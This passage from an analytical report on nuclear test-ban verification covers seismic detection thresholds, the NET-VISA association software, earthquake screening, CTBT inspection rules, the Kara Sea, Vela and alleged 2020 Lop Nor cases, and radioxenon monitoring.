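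The same rule discards real events that are small. If four primary stations are close enough to detect a weak tremor, and each has an even chance of doing so, at least two will detect it 69% of the time, but at least three only 31% of the time. Station outages make this worse. The specification requires primary stations to have data available more than 98% of the time, but the average in 2024 was 88%, according to the CTBTO.

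Arora and colleagues give an example from March 2009. Their software found a magnitude 3.2 event in central Asia using signals from three stations, and a regional network in Kazakhstan confirmed it. Only one of the three was a primary station, so those detections were not enough to include the event in the bulletin.

Kitov estimates that the bulletin is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0 in a large area of central Asia and western China. This area includes the Lop Nor test site, where US officials allege a secret test took place in 2020. Under the formula that seismologists have used for Semipalatinsk, magnitude 4.0 would correspond to an explosion of roughly 250 tons in hard rock, although the formula is less reliable for such small yields. A global estimate from the US National Academy of Sciences is of the same order. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers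 and Wingo, 2024) reports the Academy's estimate that a state would have to keep an underground test below 100 tons to be 90% confident of evading the seismic network.

The bulletin could include smaller events if the centre relaxed its criteria. However, the number of earthquakes rises about tenfold for each one-unit drop in magnitude, so the analysts would soon have more candidates than they could review.

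### A probabilistic method for linking signals

Better software can reduce both kinds of error at once. In 2009 Arora and colleagues began to rebuild the association step around Bayes' rule. Their program, NET-VISA, models where and how often seismic events occur, how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance, and how often each station logs noise. It searches for the set of events that best explains all the arrivals. For each candidate event, it combines the base rate of events at that place with a likelihood ratio that compares a real event with noise, and it deletes the candidate if "no event" is more probable.

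The older program uses only the stations that detected something. NET-VISA also considers the stations that didn't, and assigns an event a lower probability if a sensitive station near the supposed source recorded nothing.

The table shows the share of analyst-confirmed events that each of the two programs found. The first three rows come from the 2013 paper, and the data centre itself carried out the second and third evaluations. The last row covers routine operation.

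| Period | Older program | NET-VISA | Reduction in missed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, March 2009 | 70% | 88% | 62% |
| Three months from June 2012 | 75% | 86% | 45% |
| 27.5 hours after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake | 69% | 80% | 35% |
| July 2018 to July 2019 | 70% | 86% | 55% |

The paper's headline figure of about 60% fewer missed events is thus at the top of the range. The centre's tests used a different list of confirmed events and different matching rules, and included some events that neither program could have found from the automatic arrivals. In the three-month test, the share of reported events that matched nothing in the bulletin fell slightly, from 52% to 50%, so the improvement did not come from simply reporting more candidates.

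Some of those unmatched events were probably real, because the analysts' list is incomplete. The 2013 paper compared both the analysts' list and NET-VISA's with a denser American catalogue for the continental United States. Among events of magnitude 3 to 4.5, the analysts had found 7% and NET-VISA 54%, though there were only about a dozen such events. In a later trial, analysts reviewed 116 additional candidates from three days of data and accepted 42, but only six of those met the criteria for the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

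A program that learns where earthquakes usually happen might dismiss an explosion in a place that has none, so the model reserves a small probability for events anywhere on Earth. The centre's staff examined the effect on North Korea's 2013 test. The test scored about 820 in total on the program's logarithmic scale, and its unusual location lowered the score by only about 13 points. A similar reduction would matter much more for a faint explosion, which would score far lower. One real event north of New Zealand, recorded by three stations, scored just 16. The program placed it two degrees away from the analysts' location, partly because earthquakes were more common where the program put it.

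Since January 2018 the centre's analysts have used NET-VISA to suggest events that the older program missed, while keeping that program for the standard lists. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues found in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (2023) that the analysts' full list grew by about 4.6% after the change. This increase is much smaller than the gains in the table because analysts had already been finding many of the missed events by other means. NET-VISA still depends on the threshold detector at each station. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) describes an experimental successor that models the waveforms directly.

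### Screening out earthquakes

The data centre reports around 100 events a day, according to *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009). Nearly all are earthquakes. The centre applies standard tests to the bulletin and removes events that are clearly natural, or clearly man-made but not nuclear, to produce a screened version.

Depth is the simplest way to tell an earthquake from a nuclear explosion. No country has exploded a nuclear device more than about three kilometres underground, while earthquakes can start hundreds of kilometres down. An event well below any depth a tester could reach must be natural. However, depth estimates for small, shallow events are often too uncertain to use.

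According to Coyne and colleagues, the most effective test for distinguishing explosions from earthquakes compares the magnitude measured from body waves (such as P waves) with the magnitude measured from surface waves. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards from a small volume in a fraction of a second. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault over a larger area and usually for longer, which generates stronger surface waves. An explosion therefore has a lower surface-wave magnitude than an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude. If it is one unit lower, the surface waves are a tenth the size. The test cannot be applied to the many small events that produce no measurable surface waves.

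The centre also considers whether an event was offshore. A nuclear explosion in the sea would send a strong, distinctive sound through the water, which the ocean stations would normally detect.

Coxhead and Jepsen explain that the centre chose its criteria to give high confidence that they would not remove any nuclear explosion. As a result, many earthquakes stay on the list. If the tests retained practically every explosion and 30% of everything else, then at 100 events a day about 11,000 would remain at the end of the year, and in most years none of them would be a nuclear test. The likelihood ratio for an event that survived such screening would be only about three, so its presence on the list would be very weak evidence of a violation.

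Seismology cannot give the centre enough evidence to declare that an event was a nuclear explosion, because a large chemical explosion produces much the same waves. According to Chalmers and Wingo, the British government has argued that no remote method can show unambiguously that an underground event was a nuclear explosion. If radioactive gas or dust escapes, traces in the air can sometimes settle the question. States can also remove some of the ambiguity by notifying the CTBTO of chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, as the treaty encourages them to do.

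### Who decides what happened

The treaty also gives the centre no authority to say that a state has broken it. Coxhead and Jepsen stress that even the technical question of what an event was is for member states to decide. The treaty's secretariat, whose staff may not take instructions from any government, must process and report the data by agreed procedures and make everything available, "both raw and processed", to all member states. In nuclear safeguards and under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an international agency assesses the information and reports to governments on compliance.

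Under the test ban, a government that doubts another's analysis can obtain the same recordings and repeat the work. This is a clear advantage over the arrangement that led to the Soviet yield dispute, in which Washington kept its conversion formula secret. It is also hard to deny that an event took place when the evidence comes from sensors in several countries, built to agreed specifications, with digitally signed data.

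No neutral body settles disagreements about what a seismic event was. Most states have set up, or can set up, national data centres to interpret the recordings. Some centres have only a few staff who read the bulletins, while others can reanalyse all the recordings. Governments with little expertise may end up following an ally.

Member states may also use *national technical means* (their own satellites, sensors and other technical sources) if they follow "generally recognized principles of international law", including respect for sovereignty. According to Chalmers and Wingo, some negotiators wanted to exclude such information from inspection requests but did not succeed. A request may rest on IMS data, a state's own technical information, or both. A government that relies on secret sources must still decide how much to reveal, because others may not believe a conclusion they cannot check.

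### Clarification and the inspection vote

Before requesting an inspection, states should "whenever possible" try to clear up their concerns. A state can question the suspected state directly, which must answer within 48 hours. It can also ask the head of the secretariat for relevant information, or go through the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, which must pass on an answer within 96 hours of the request. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can ask for more detail and then for a special meeting of the council.

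Negotiators disagreed about whether these steps should be compulsory. Some, including India, Pakistan and Israel, wanted to require clarification before any inspection. Others feared that a violator would use it to delay inspectors while the evidence faded. The compromise allows a state to skip the process, but it must explain why in its inspection request. Chalmers and Wingo point out that nobody has settled what counts as making "every effort". A working group in Vienna began drafting guidelines in 2002 and shelved them a year later.

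An inspection can go ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it, and the council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. Because the number is fixed, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Several Western governments wanted inspections to proceed unless the council voted to stop them, while China held out for a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. If the council approves, up to 40 inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for as long as 130 days. They would look for disturbed ground, sample for radioactive gases and listen for the small aftershocks of a collapsing cavity. Speed matters because the aftershocks die away and some of the most useful gases decay within weeks.

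The treaty does not define how probable a violation must be before members vote for an inspection. A US National Academy of Sciences committee, quoted by Chalmers and Wingo, conceded that the council might demand so much evidence that it never ordered one. Coxhead and Jepsen are more hopeful, arguing that members would be less likely to suspect a political motive because a shared network would probably have recorded the event, whereas requests under other treaties would usually depend on one government's intelligence. Shared recordings may persuade the council that something happened, but they would do less to persuade members who think it was an earthquake or who do not want to offend the suspected state.

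States must also avoid abusing the right to inspect. If the council rejects a request because it is frivolous or abusive, or stops an inspection for that reason, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations. It can also suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. An honest request that leads inspectors to the site of an earthquake would not by itself be frivolous or abusive, and treating it as abuse would discourage states from requesting inspections in the uncertain cases that inspections are meant for.

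None of these procedures is available yet, because the treaty enters into force only when all 44 states on a fixed list have ratified it. By August 2025 only 35 had done so, according to the CTBTO. The other nine include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In the meantime, the stations operate provisionally and states receive the data, but no state can demand an inspection or a formal answer.

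### The Kara Sea, August 1997

Less than a year after the treaty opened for signature, the United States suspected Russia of breaking it. On 16 August 1997, seismic stations in northern Europe and Russia recorded a tremor with a magnitude of about 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the former Soviet test site in the Arctic. American satellites had detected activity at the site at about the same time. Early US analysis placed the tremor near the site and suggested that it might have been an explosion. The United States asked Russia for an explanation, and by the end of the month newspapers had reported the suspicion. Russia replied that the tremor was an earthquake at sea.

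The satellite images strengthened the other piece of American evidence less than they appeared to. Russia used the site for *subcritical* experiments, which produce no self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction and which the nuclear powers regard as legal. Summer activity there was therefore to be expected whether or not Russia was preparing a nuclear test.

The tremor's location was more informative. When seismologists combined readings from more stations, they placed it under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. The prototype of the international data centre also placed it offshore. An explosion there would have required a secret operation at sea, unrelated to the activity at the test site.

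The tremor was too small for the usual comparison of body and surface waves, so seismologists compared two types of body wave instead. Explosions tend to produce strong P waves and relatively weak S waves, which shake the rock from side to side. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University examined recordings from northern Finland and found that the S waves were too strong for an explosion, judging by earlier nuclear tests on Novaya Zemlya. Norwegian seismologists were more cautious about the ratio of P to S waves, which varied from station to station. They also found a much smaller tremor from about the same place about four hours later. Aftershocks are common after an earthquake, but one does not rule out an explosion.

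In early November, after a panel of outside experts had reviewed the evidence, the CIA stated that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the test site. The agency did not call it an earthquake. The statement came eleven weeks after the tremor, although the offshore location had been available for most of that time. Independent scientists could challenge the accusation because they had recordings from the international network and other open stations. Even if the treaty had been in force, an inspection would have helped little because the inspectors would have had to search the seabed.

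The US Senate voted against ratifying the test ban treaty in 1999, and Arora and colleagues list the difficulty of seismic monitoring among the main reasons.

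## Accusations that rest on one sensor: the 1979 flash and the 2020 tremor near Lop Nor

In the Kara Sea case, outside scientists could check the accusation against recordings from several stations. For two other suspected nuclear tests, the main public evidence came from one satellite in 1979 and one seismic station in 2020. A White House panel judged the 1979 signal probably false. In 2026 US officials presented the 2020 signal as evidence of a secret Chinese test. Experts still disagree about both.

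### The double flash

Early on 22 September 1979, an ageing American satellite called Vela 6911 recorded two pulses of light within a fraction of a second, apparently from the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. The United States had launched the Vela satellites to watch for violations of the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. Vela 6911 carried two light sensors, called bhangmeters, which tracked changes in brightness in fine detail. They took no pictures, so analysts could not tell where in the satellite's huge field of view the light had come from.

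The sensors detected nuclear explosions in the air by their unusual double flash. The fireball first flashes for about a millisecond, and then its shock wave heats the surrounding air until it becomes opaque and hides the fireball. As this shell of air expands and cools, it becomes transparent again and the fireball shines through. This second flash lasts much longer and carries about 99% of the light and heat. Larger explosions have a longer gap between the flashes, and the gap in 1979 suggested a yield of no more than about three kilotons.

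The Vela satellites had detected 41 earlier explosions by this pattern, and fallout or other evidence had confirmed every one. That record offers limited reassurance because it dates from years when France and China often tested openly in the atmosphere. If some unknown process produced a convincing false double flash once a decade on average, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in ten years. By 1979 only China was openly testing in the atmosphere, and it did not test in the southern oceans. If secret tests there also happened about once a decade, a double flash from that region would be as likely to be false as real.

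The two sensors' readings were also inconsistent. The sensors differed in sensitivity, but the ratio between their readings of the same distant flash should stay roughly constant. On 22 September the ratio looked normal in the first pulse and abnormal in the second. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, convened a panel of outside scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel took the mismatch as a sign that the light had come from very near the satellite, where more of the source could be in one sensor's field of view than in the other's. In mid-1980 it concluded that a small meteoroid hitting the satellite and throwing off debris that reflected sunlight was a more likely explanation than a nuclear explosion (Wright and De Geer, 2017, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*).

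The panel also compared the flash with the "zoo", the analysts' name for unexplained signals that had triggered Vela sensors over the years. Some of them shared features with nuclear signals. The comparison was sensible because the zoo was the closest thing available to a collection of known false alarms. But since nobody knew what had caused these signals, the panel could not calculate how often one would reproduce both pulses with the right timing. It offered a collective judgement without a probability and did not rule out a nuclear explosion.

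Wright and De Geer object that the panel gave no model of how a meteoroid could have produced the signal. They also say that the same satellite had recorded a similar mismatch in the second pulse of confirmed explosions, although there it began later. If so, the mismatch is much weaker evidence of a false alarm than the panel believed, and the remaining dispute is over how much its earlier onset in 1979 matters.

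Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Naval Research Laboratory and Los Alamos National Laboratory thought a nuclear test more likely. Suspicion fell on Israel, possibly with South African help, and neither country has acknowledged a test. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel was responsible. He had brokered Israel's peace treaty with Egypt less than a year before, so an official finding against Israel would have been damaging. Some critics suspected that the panel had given the White House the answer it wanted.

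The government looked hard for other evidence, but almost three weeks after the flash, officials still had nothing to corroborate the satellite. Aircraft sampled the air for radioactive debris and found none. The best corroboration appears in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, a companion article by De Geer and Wright (2018). It concludes that radioactive iodine-131 in the thyroids of some Australian sheep is consistent with fallout from a low-yield test in the southern Indian Ocean. It also draws on declassified letters that describe underwater sound recordings favouring a test.

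A light sensor, a sheep's thyroid and an underwater microphone are unlikely to give false signals for the same reason, so agreement among them would be strong evidence. However, investigators who already know the date of a suspected test may examine many kinds of record and remember the ones that fit. The Navy's detailed analysis of the underwater sounds remained classified, so outside scientists had to judge it from other people's descriptions. De Geer and Wright have made a nuclear test the more probable explanation, but they published their case nearly four decades after the flash.

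### The accusation against China

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the second accusation at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026. He said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had hidden them by weakening their seismic signals (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He presented no measurements. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist in nuclear weapons, found no sign of an explosion in the public seismic data, according to Michigan Public (2026).

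Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, responded the same day. He said that the IMS had not detected any event with the characteristics of a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding (Floyd 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*).

Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave the first technical details on 17 February. A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from the Lop Nor test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor. Yeaw said he saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced the previous October that American tests would resume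 "on an equal basis" with those of other countries.

In a second statement that day, the CTBTO (2026) reported two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes at which it can identify events consistent with a nuclear test, so it could not confidently assess their cause from these data alone. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, found it unclear why the organisation had first reported no such event and then, 11 days later, reported two events. The statements are compatible because the first concerned only events that looked like nuclear tests, but a reader could easily have taken the second for a retraction.

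The US wording also changed. According to Newsday, Yeaw told the Geneva conference on 23 February that comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes indicated a "probable explosion". Washington still said that China had conducted a nuclear test, but the seismic evidence it described supported a weaker claim.

### What one station can show

To get from the Makanchi recording to a violation, an analyst has to answer several separate questions.

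| Question | What the recording offers | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an explosion? | A ratio of wave types that fits an explosion but also some earthquakes | Recordings from several directions |
| Was it at the test site? | A rough direction and distance | Arrival times at nearer stations |
| Was it nuclear? | Nothing | Radioactive gas or particles, or an inspection |
| How large was it? | About 3 to 15 tonnes, if nothing muffled it | Evidence of a cavity, and its size |

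Specialists at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, examined the first question. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that the ratio of wave types was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he thought a natural event was still possible. According to the Arms Control Association, NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

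The number of stations matters because an earthquake does not radiate its waves evenly. A station in one direction may receive strong P waves and weak S waves, as it would from an explosion, while a station elsewhere receives the opposite. With stations on several sides, analysts can see the whole pattern.

The comparison with past explosions also depends on calibration. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for China's known tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996. Even the smallest test would have moved the ground about 140 times as much as a magnitude 2.75 event. A ratio that separates large explosions from large earthquakes may be less reliable for signals close to the background noise.

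Natural earthquakes do happen in the area. One of magnitude 4.8 struck close to the test site in February 2022. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared recordings from central Asia and found that the waveforms resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. The earthquake was large enough for analysts to compare signals at many stations, as far away as Alaska.

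The location of the 2020 tremor is also uncertain, because one station gives only a rough direction and distance. At 720 kilometres, a five-degree error in direction would shift the location by about 63 kilometres. The CTBTO's coordinates for its two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts both more than 100 kilometres from the test site. With errors this large, the events could have happened at the site or well outside it.

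Explanations of the second signal conflict. Yeaw described a single explosion. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, an August analysis from the German research institute SWP (2026), argues that an explosion in a cavity may have caused the first signal and the cavity's collapse the second. It adds that neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast would produce such a signature. NORSAR's assessment does not support that confidence, and two small earthquakes can occur seconds apart.

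The collapse theory has a further difficulty. Steven Gibbons, a seismologist who also worked on the 2022 earthquake, examined the trace that US officials had released. In a post quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, he noted a signal about ten seconds before the one the officials had identified as the explosion's first arrival. If they were right, the earlier signal cannot have come from a cavity collapsing after the explosion. If the earlier signal was the explosion, they had identified the wrong one. Gibbons had not yet reached a conclusion when he wrote the post.

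SWP also says national monitoring stations recorded the event but does not identify the stations. The governments that hold these recordings could resolve much of the argument about location and wave types by publishing them.

No one could answer the third question from a seismic recording. Christopher Wright, who co-wrote the Vela studies, said in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a chemical explosion of only a few tons could have caused the shaking. Chemical explosions are legal under the test ban, and the nuclear powers regard subcritical experiments as legal too. Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting radioactive traces from the event.

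### Why silence proves little

Exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity produces a much weaker seismic signal, because the blast spreads out before it reaches the walls and crushes less of the surrounding rock. DiNanno accused China of using this technique, called *decoupling*.

Decoupling can reduce the seismic signal by a large but uncertain factor. The Arms Control Association cites a National Academy of Sciences report that puts the factor at 20 to 40 in hard rock, and at 70 in the best recorded case, which was in salt. Kitov gives only 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities. A signal that looks like 10 tons could therefore come from an ordinary 10-ton explosion, a muffled one of 700 tons, or anything in between. Sources also disagree about the type of rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop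 Nur*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, consider the area's salt lake suitable for decoupling, while the Arms Control Association notes that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock.

SWP starts from the US estimate of 10 tons and multiplies it by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons. It then argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments are much smaller. This argument is circular, because the yield is that high only if China muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the suspicion that the explosion was a nuclear test.

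Decoupling also weakens the case for China's innocence. In hard rock, a muffled explosion of 400 tons would produce a seismic signal like that of a 10 to 20 ton explosion, far below the 500 tonnes at which the CTBTO can identify a test. Suppose its network has a 5% chance of identifying a muffled test and almost no chance of identifying a test that did not happen. If the network identified no test, the probability that China had conducted a muffled one would fall only from 10% to about 9.5%.

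Satellite images have a similar limitation. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. They call the result inconclusive because China could have tested elsewhere on the large site or in an existing tunnel without leaving a visible trace. Other analysts have since reported new tunnels and drilling at Lop Nor. That work may be preparation for nuclear tests, but the United States and Russia also maintain and expand their old test sites.

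Hiding a test is still difficult. Kitov estimates that concealing a one-kiloton explosion takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. Digging it would mean removing some 33,500 cubic metres of rock. Radioactive gas might still escape through cracks, and satellites, air samplers or informants could expose the test even if the seismic network recorded nothing useful.

### How many other tremors look like this one?

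The US case would be much easier to assess if analysts knew how often harmless events near Lop Nor produce similar signals at Makanchi. Kitov's study gives a rough idea of how many small events they would have to consider. He reprocessed IMS recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 for a region about the size of France, using 76 past events as templates to search for similar waveforms. This method can find weaker signals than the standard detector, but only if they resemble a template.

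The software produced 30 candidate events in the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. The Reviewed Event Bulletin contained one, a magnitude 3.87 event more than an hour after the alleged test. Rodgers and Bermudez found what was evidently the same event in the US Geological Survey's catalogue, about 200 kilometres from the test site, and thought it unlikely to be related. Two-thirds of Kitov's candidates fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industrial work. No analyst had reviewed them, so some may be spurious, and Kitov does not single out the disputed event.

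Ten candidates a day would be more than 3,600 a year. If US analysts searched years of recordings for suspicious events near the test site, they were likely to find a few with explosion-like wave ratios even if China had conducted no tests in those years. To account for this, an outsider would need to know how many events the analysts examined and how many looked equally suspicious. The US government has not published either figure.

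The case would be far stronger if another source had identified the date and time before anyone looked at the seismic data, because a matching weak signal would then be less likely to be a coincidence. During the busiest hours, which include the time of the alleged test, Kitov's candidates appeared about once every 80 minutes. A ten-minute window chosen in advance would therefore contain a candidate by chance about 12% of the time, and a candidate close to the test site much less often.

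Researchers can at least create more known explosions for comparison. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the agency used a tunnel to imitate a decoupled test. Rodgers and Bermudez describe similar experiments between 2021 and 2023 and suggest that the results may have made US officials more confident about the 2020 event.

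These experiments can show what signals a muffled explosion produces, which would improve estimates of detection probability. They cannot establish the false-alarm rate, because that depends on how often earthquakes and mining blasts around Lop Nor produce the same signals at Makanchi. Analysts would also have to correct for differences between the rock at the experimental site and in western China. Similar corrections caused years of argument over the yields of Soviet tests.

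### Secret evidence

The US government may know much more than it has said. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether it had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings. Science lists evidence that could expose a small test, including images of a containment vessel before its installation, intercepted conversations among weapons scientists, and radioactive traces collected by American aircraft. US officials have not revealed whether they have any such evidence for the 2020 event. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a 9 March Washington Post report that US intelligence agencies believe China conducted a series of very small tests in recent years.

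Such evidence could reasonably convince an American official who has seen it. Other governments have only the accusation, and how much it should persuade them depends on how much they trust Washington. Suppose a government initially puts the probability of a Chinese test at 10%. If it thinks the United States would make this accusation in 60% of cases where China had tested and 10% of cases where it had not, the likelihood ratio is 6 and the probability rises to 40%. If it suspects that Washington wants a reason to resume testing, it might raise its estimate of the chance of an accusation without a test to 30%. The ratio then falls to 2, and the probability rises only to 18%.

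An accusation can still carry weight when the accuser has a good record or when people with conflicting interests have seen the evidence. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2026) took the lack of dispute in Congress as a sign that the US government was confident. But when the paper was written in mid-February, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation. SWP accepts that Washington has good reasons to protect its sources. It considers the public evidence inconclusive but still advises Germany to take a possible violation seriously. That is enough for an ally to adjust its policy, but an international body would have difficulty condemning China on the same basis.

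The United States could show its evidence privately to a few other governments. Their agreement would help most if they could examine the raw data and had no strong interest in the result. Governments that saw only a summary would be relying on the same U.S. analysts, so their support would add little independent evidence.

China also runs a large seismic network whose data could help, but most of the data are closed to outsiders. Paul Richards, the Columbia University seismologist who worked on the Kara Sea tremor, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have relevant recordings and urged other countries to encourage China to share them. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow monitoring stations as close to Lop Nor as those the United States permits near its test site in Nevada. A refusal is only weak evidence of guilt, because a country may want to protect a secret weapons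 site whether or not it has broken a test ban. And since the treaty is not in force, it does not oblige China to answer questions about the tremor.

Recordings that a state released after being accused would invite suspicion of tampering. This is less of a concern with data from IMS stations, which is signed and transmitted as events happen. To look for tampering, analysts could compare Chinese recordings of larger, undisputed earthquakes with foreign ones, then check whether several Chinese stations gave a consistent location for the disputed event.

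Physical evidence may also survive. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Geneva conference that the IMS "was never meant to stand alone" and that the treaty's other tools, including inspections, could address explosions too small for it to identify. Radioactive gases from 2020 would mostly have decayed, but an underground cavity can last for years, and Science describes gravity, electrical and seismic surveys that could locate one. A cavity would not prove a nuclear test, because China could have dug it for permitted experiments. If US officials had named a precise location before the inspectors arrived, finding no cavity there would undermine the accusation.

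## Radioactive traces in the air: separating tests from medical isotope plants

Splitting atoms leaves a mixture of radioactive isotopes, called fission products, that no earthquake or chemical explosion can make. If some of this material reaches an air sampler, analysts can use it to determine whether an explosion was nuclear, which they cannot do with seismic waves. CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis* calls such traces the "smoking gun". But reactors and the plants that make isotopes for hospitals also split atoms, and their waste gases drift past the same samplers. Analysts have to rule out these sources before they can attribute a detection to a test.

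### When a count becomes a detection

The rock around an underground test traps most of the fission products. Xenon, a gas that reacts with almost nothing, can escape through cracks, so half of the 80 IMS stations that filter the air for radioactive particles are also due to have xenon detectors. These look for four radioactive forms of xenon. Half of any xenon-135 decays within 9 hours, while the half-lives of xenon-133m, xenon-133 and xenon-131m are about 2, 5 and 12 days. (The "m" marks a nucleus with extra energy.)

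*Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (De Geer, 2012) describes one common instrument. It draws about a cubic metre of air an hour over activated charcoal for 12 hours, spends seven hours extracting roughly one cubic centimetre of xenon, and counts radioactive decays for another 11 hours. It can detect about 0.2 millibecquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre of air, or one decay every 83 minutes.

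Even clean air produces some counts, because of cosmic rays and natural radioactivity around the detector. In 1968 the American chemist Lloyd Currie published what became the standard way of deciding when a sample exceeds this background. Suppose a detector records an average of B counts from background alone, and analysts subtract a blank measurement of the same length from each sample's count. If the sample contains no xenon, the result averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(2B). To limit false alarms to 5%, analysts set a *decision limit* 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

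decision limit = 1.645 × √(2B) ≈ 2.33 × √B

A sample whose true contribution equalled the decision limit would fall below it half the time. Currie therefore defined a second, higher figure, the *detection limit*, which is the contribution that analysts would miss only 5% of the time:

detection limit ≈ 2.71 + 4.65 × √B

With 100 background counts, the decision limit, which sets the false-alarm rate, is about 23 extra counts. The detection limit, the signal size with a 95% chance of being detected, is about 49.

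A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for a laboratory with a few samples, but it produces many false detections in a network that takes thousands. *Trends in worldwide background of CTBT-relevant xenon isotopes based on IMS data*, by the CTBTO scientists Gheddou and Kalinowski, compiles results from 80,000 xenon measurements over six years, or about 13,000 a year. If none of those samples had contained xenon, a 5% rate would still have produced about 670 false detections of xenon-133 every year. Testing for all four forms of xenon would have produced at least one false detection in almost 2,500 samples a year, assuming independent errors. A rate of 0.1% would reduce the false detections of xenon-133 to about 13 a year, but it would raise the detection limit from 49 to 71 in the example with 100 background counts.

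### The background from civilian plants

Most detections are real xenon from civilian sources. Producers of molybdenum-99, which hospitals need for medical scans, irradiate uranium for several days and then dissolve it, which releases xenon. A large plant can emit 10 trillion becquerels of xenon-133 in a day, about as much as a one-kiloton underground test would release if 0.1% of its xenon leaked out after three days. Power reactors usually emit much less.

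Background levels of radioactive xenon vary widely from place to place. *Updated Worldwide Background of CTBT-Relevant Xenon Isotopes* (Gheddou, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2017) reports up to 10 becquerels per cubic metre near an isotope plant in Jakarta, about 50,000 times the smallest concentration a good detector can find. It describes how hard it was to detect a small release from any other source there. The air in Tahiti contains almost no radioactive xenon. In late 2016 the Chalk River reactor in Canada stopped making medical isotopes, and xenon levels fell at stations in Virginia and Newfoundland, which confirmed that the reactor had been a major source of the xenon they detected.

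The data centre therefore compares each xenon reading with the same station's history. It assigns level A to a sample with no detectable xenon, level B to one with a typical amount and level C to one with an unusually large amount. For each isotope, it calculates the boundary between B and C from up to a year of readings:

threshold = median + 3 × (upper quartile − lower quartile)

At a station with a median of 0.3 millibecquerels and quartiles of 0.2 and 0.5, the threshold would be 1.2. A reading of 1 would be unremarkable there but would count as level C on a remote island. Particle samples have a separate scale of five levels.

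| Category | Meaning | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Particles, levels 1 and 2 | Only natural radioactivity | A test that released no particles |
| Particles, level 3 | Man-made isotopes typical of the station | A small release from a test |
| Particles, level 4 | One treaty-relevant isotope above the usual range | A civilian source |
| Particles, level 5 | At least two such isotopes | A reactor accident or other civilian source |
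| Xenon, level A | No xenon detected | A test that leaked little or nothing |
| Xenon, level B | A typical amount for the station | A leak hidden in the background |
| Xenon, level C | An unusually large amount for the station | An unusual civilian release |

Level 5 samples go to two of the network's 16 radionuclide laboratories, where analysis can take seven days. The laboratories can confirm which isotopes are present, but as with seismic events, member states judge the cause.

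Of the 80,000 xenon measurements, 52% were level A, 43% level B and 4% level C. Level C made up about 3,200 samples, more than one a day. North Korea, the only country known to have tested in those years, did so four times, so nearly all the level C samples must have had civilian causes. A level C result by itself is very weak evidence of a nuclear test.

### Using the mixture of isotopes

The proportions of the xenon isotopes can tell analysts more than the amount. Longer-lived isotopes build up in a power reactor over months of operation, while an explosion produces all its xenon at once, so its mixture has relatively more of the short-lived isotopes. Wind dilutes all of them equally, so their ratios change only through radioactive decay, which analysts can calculate.

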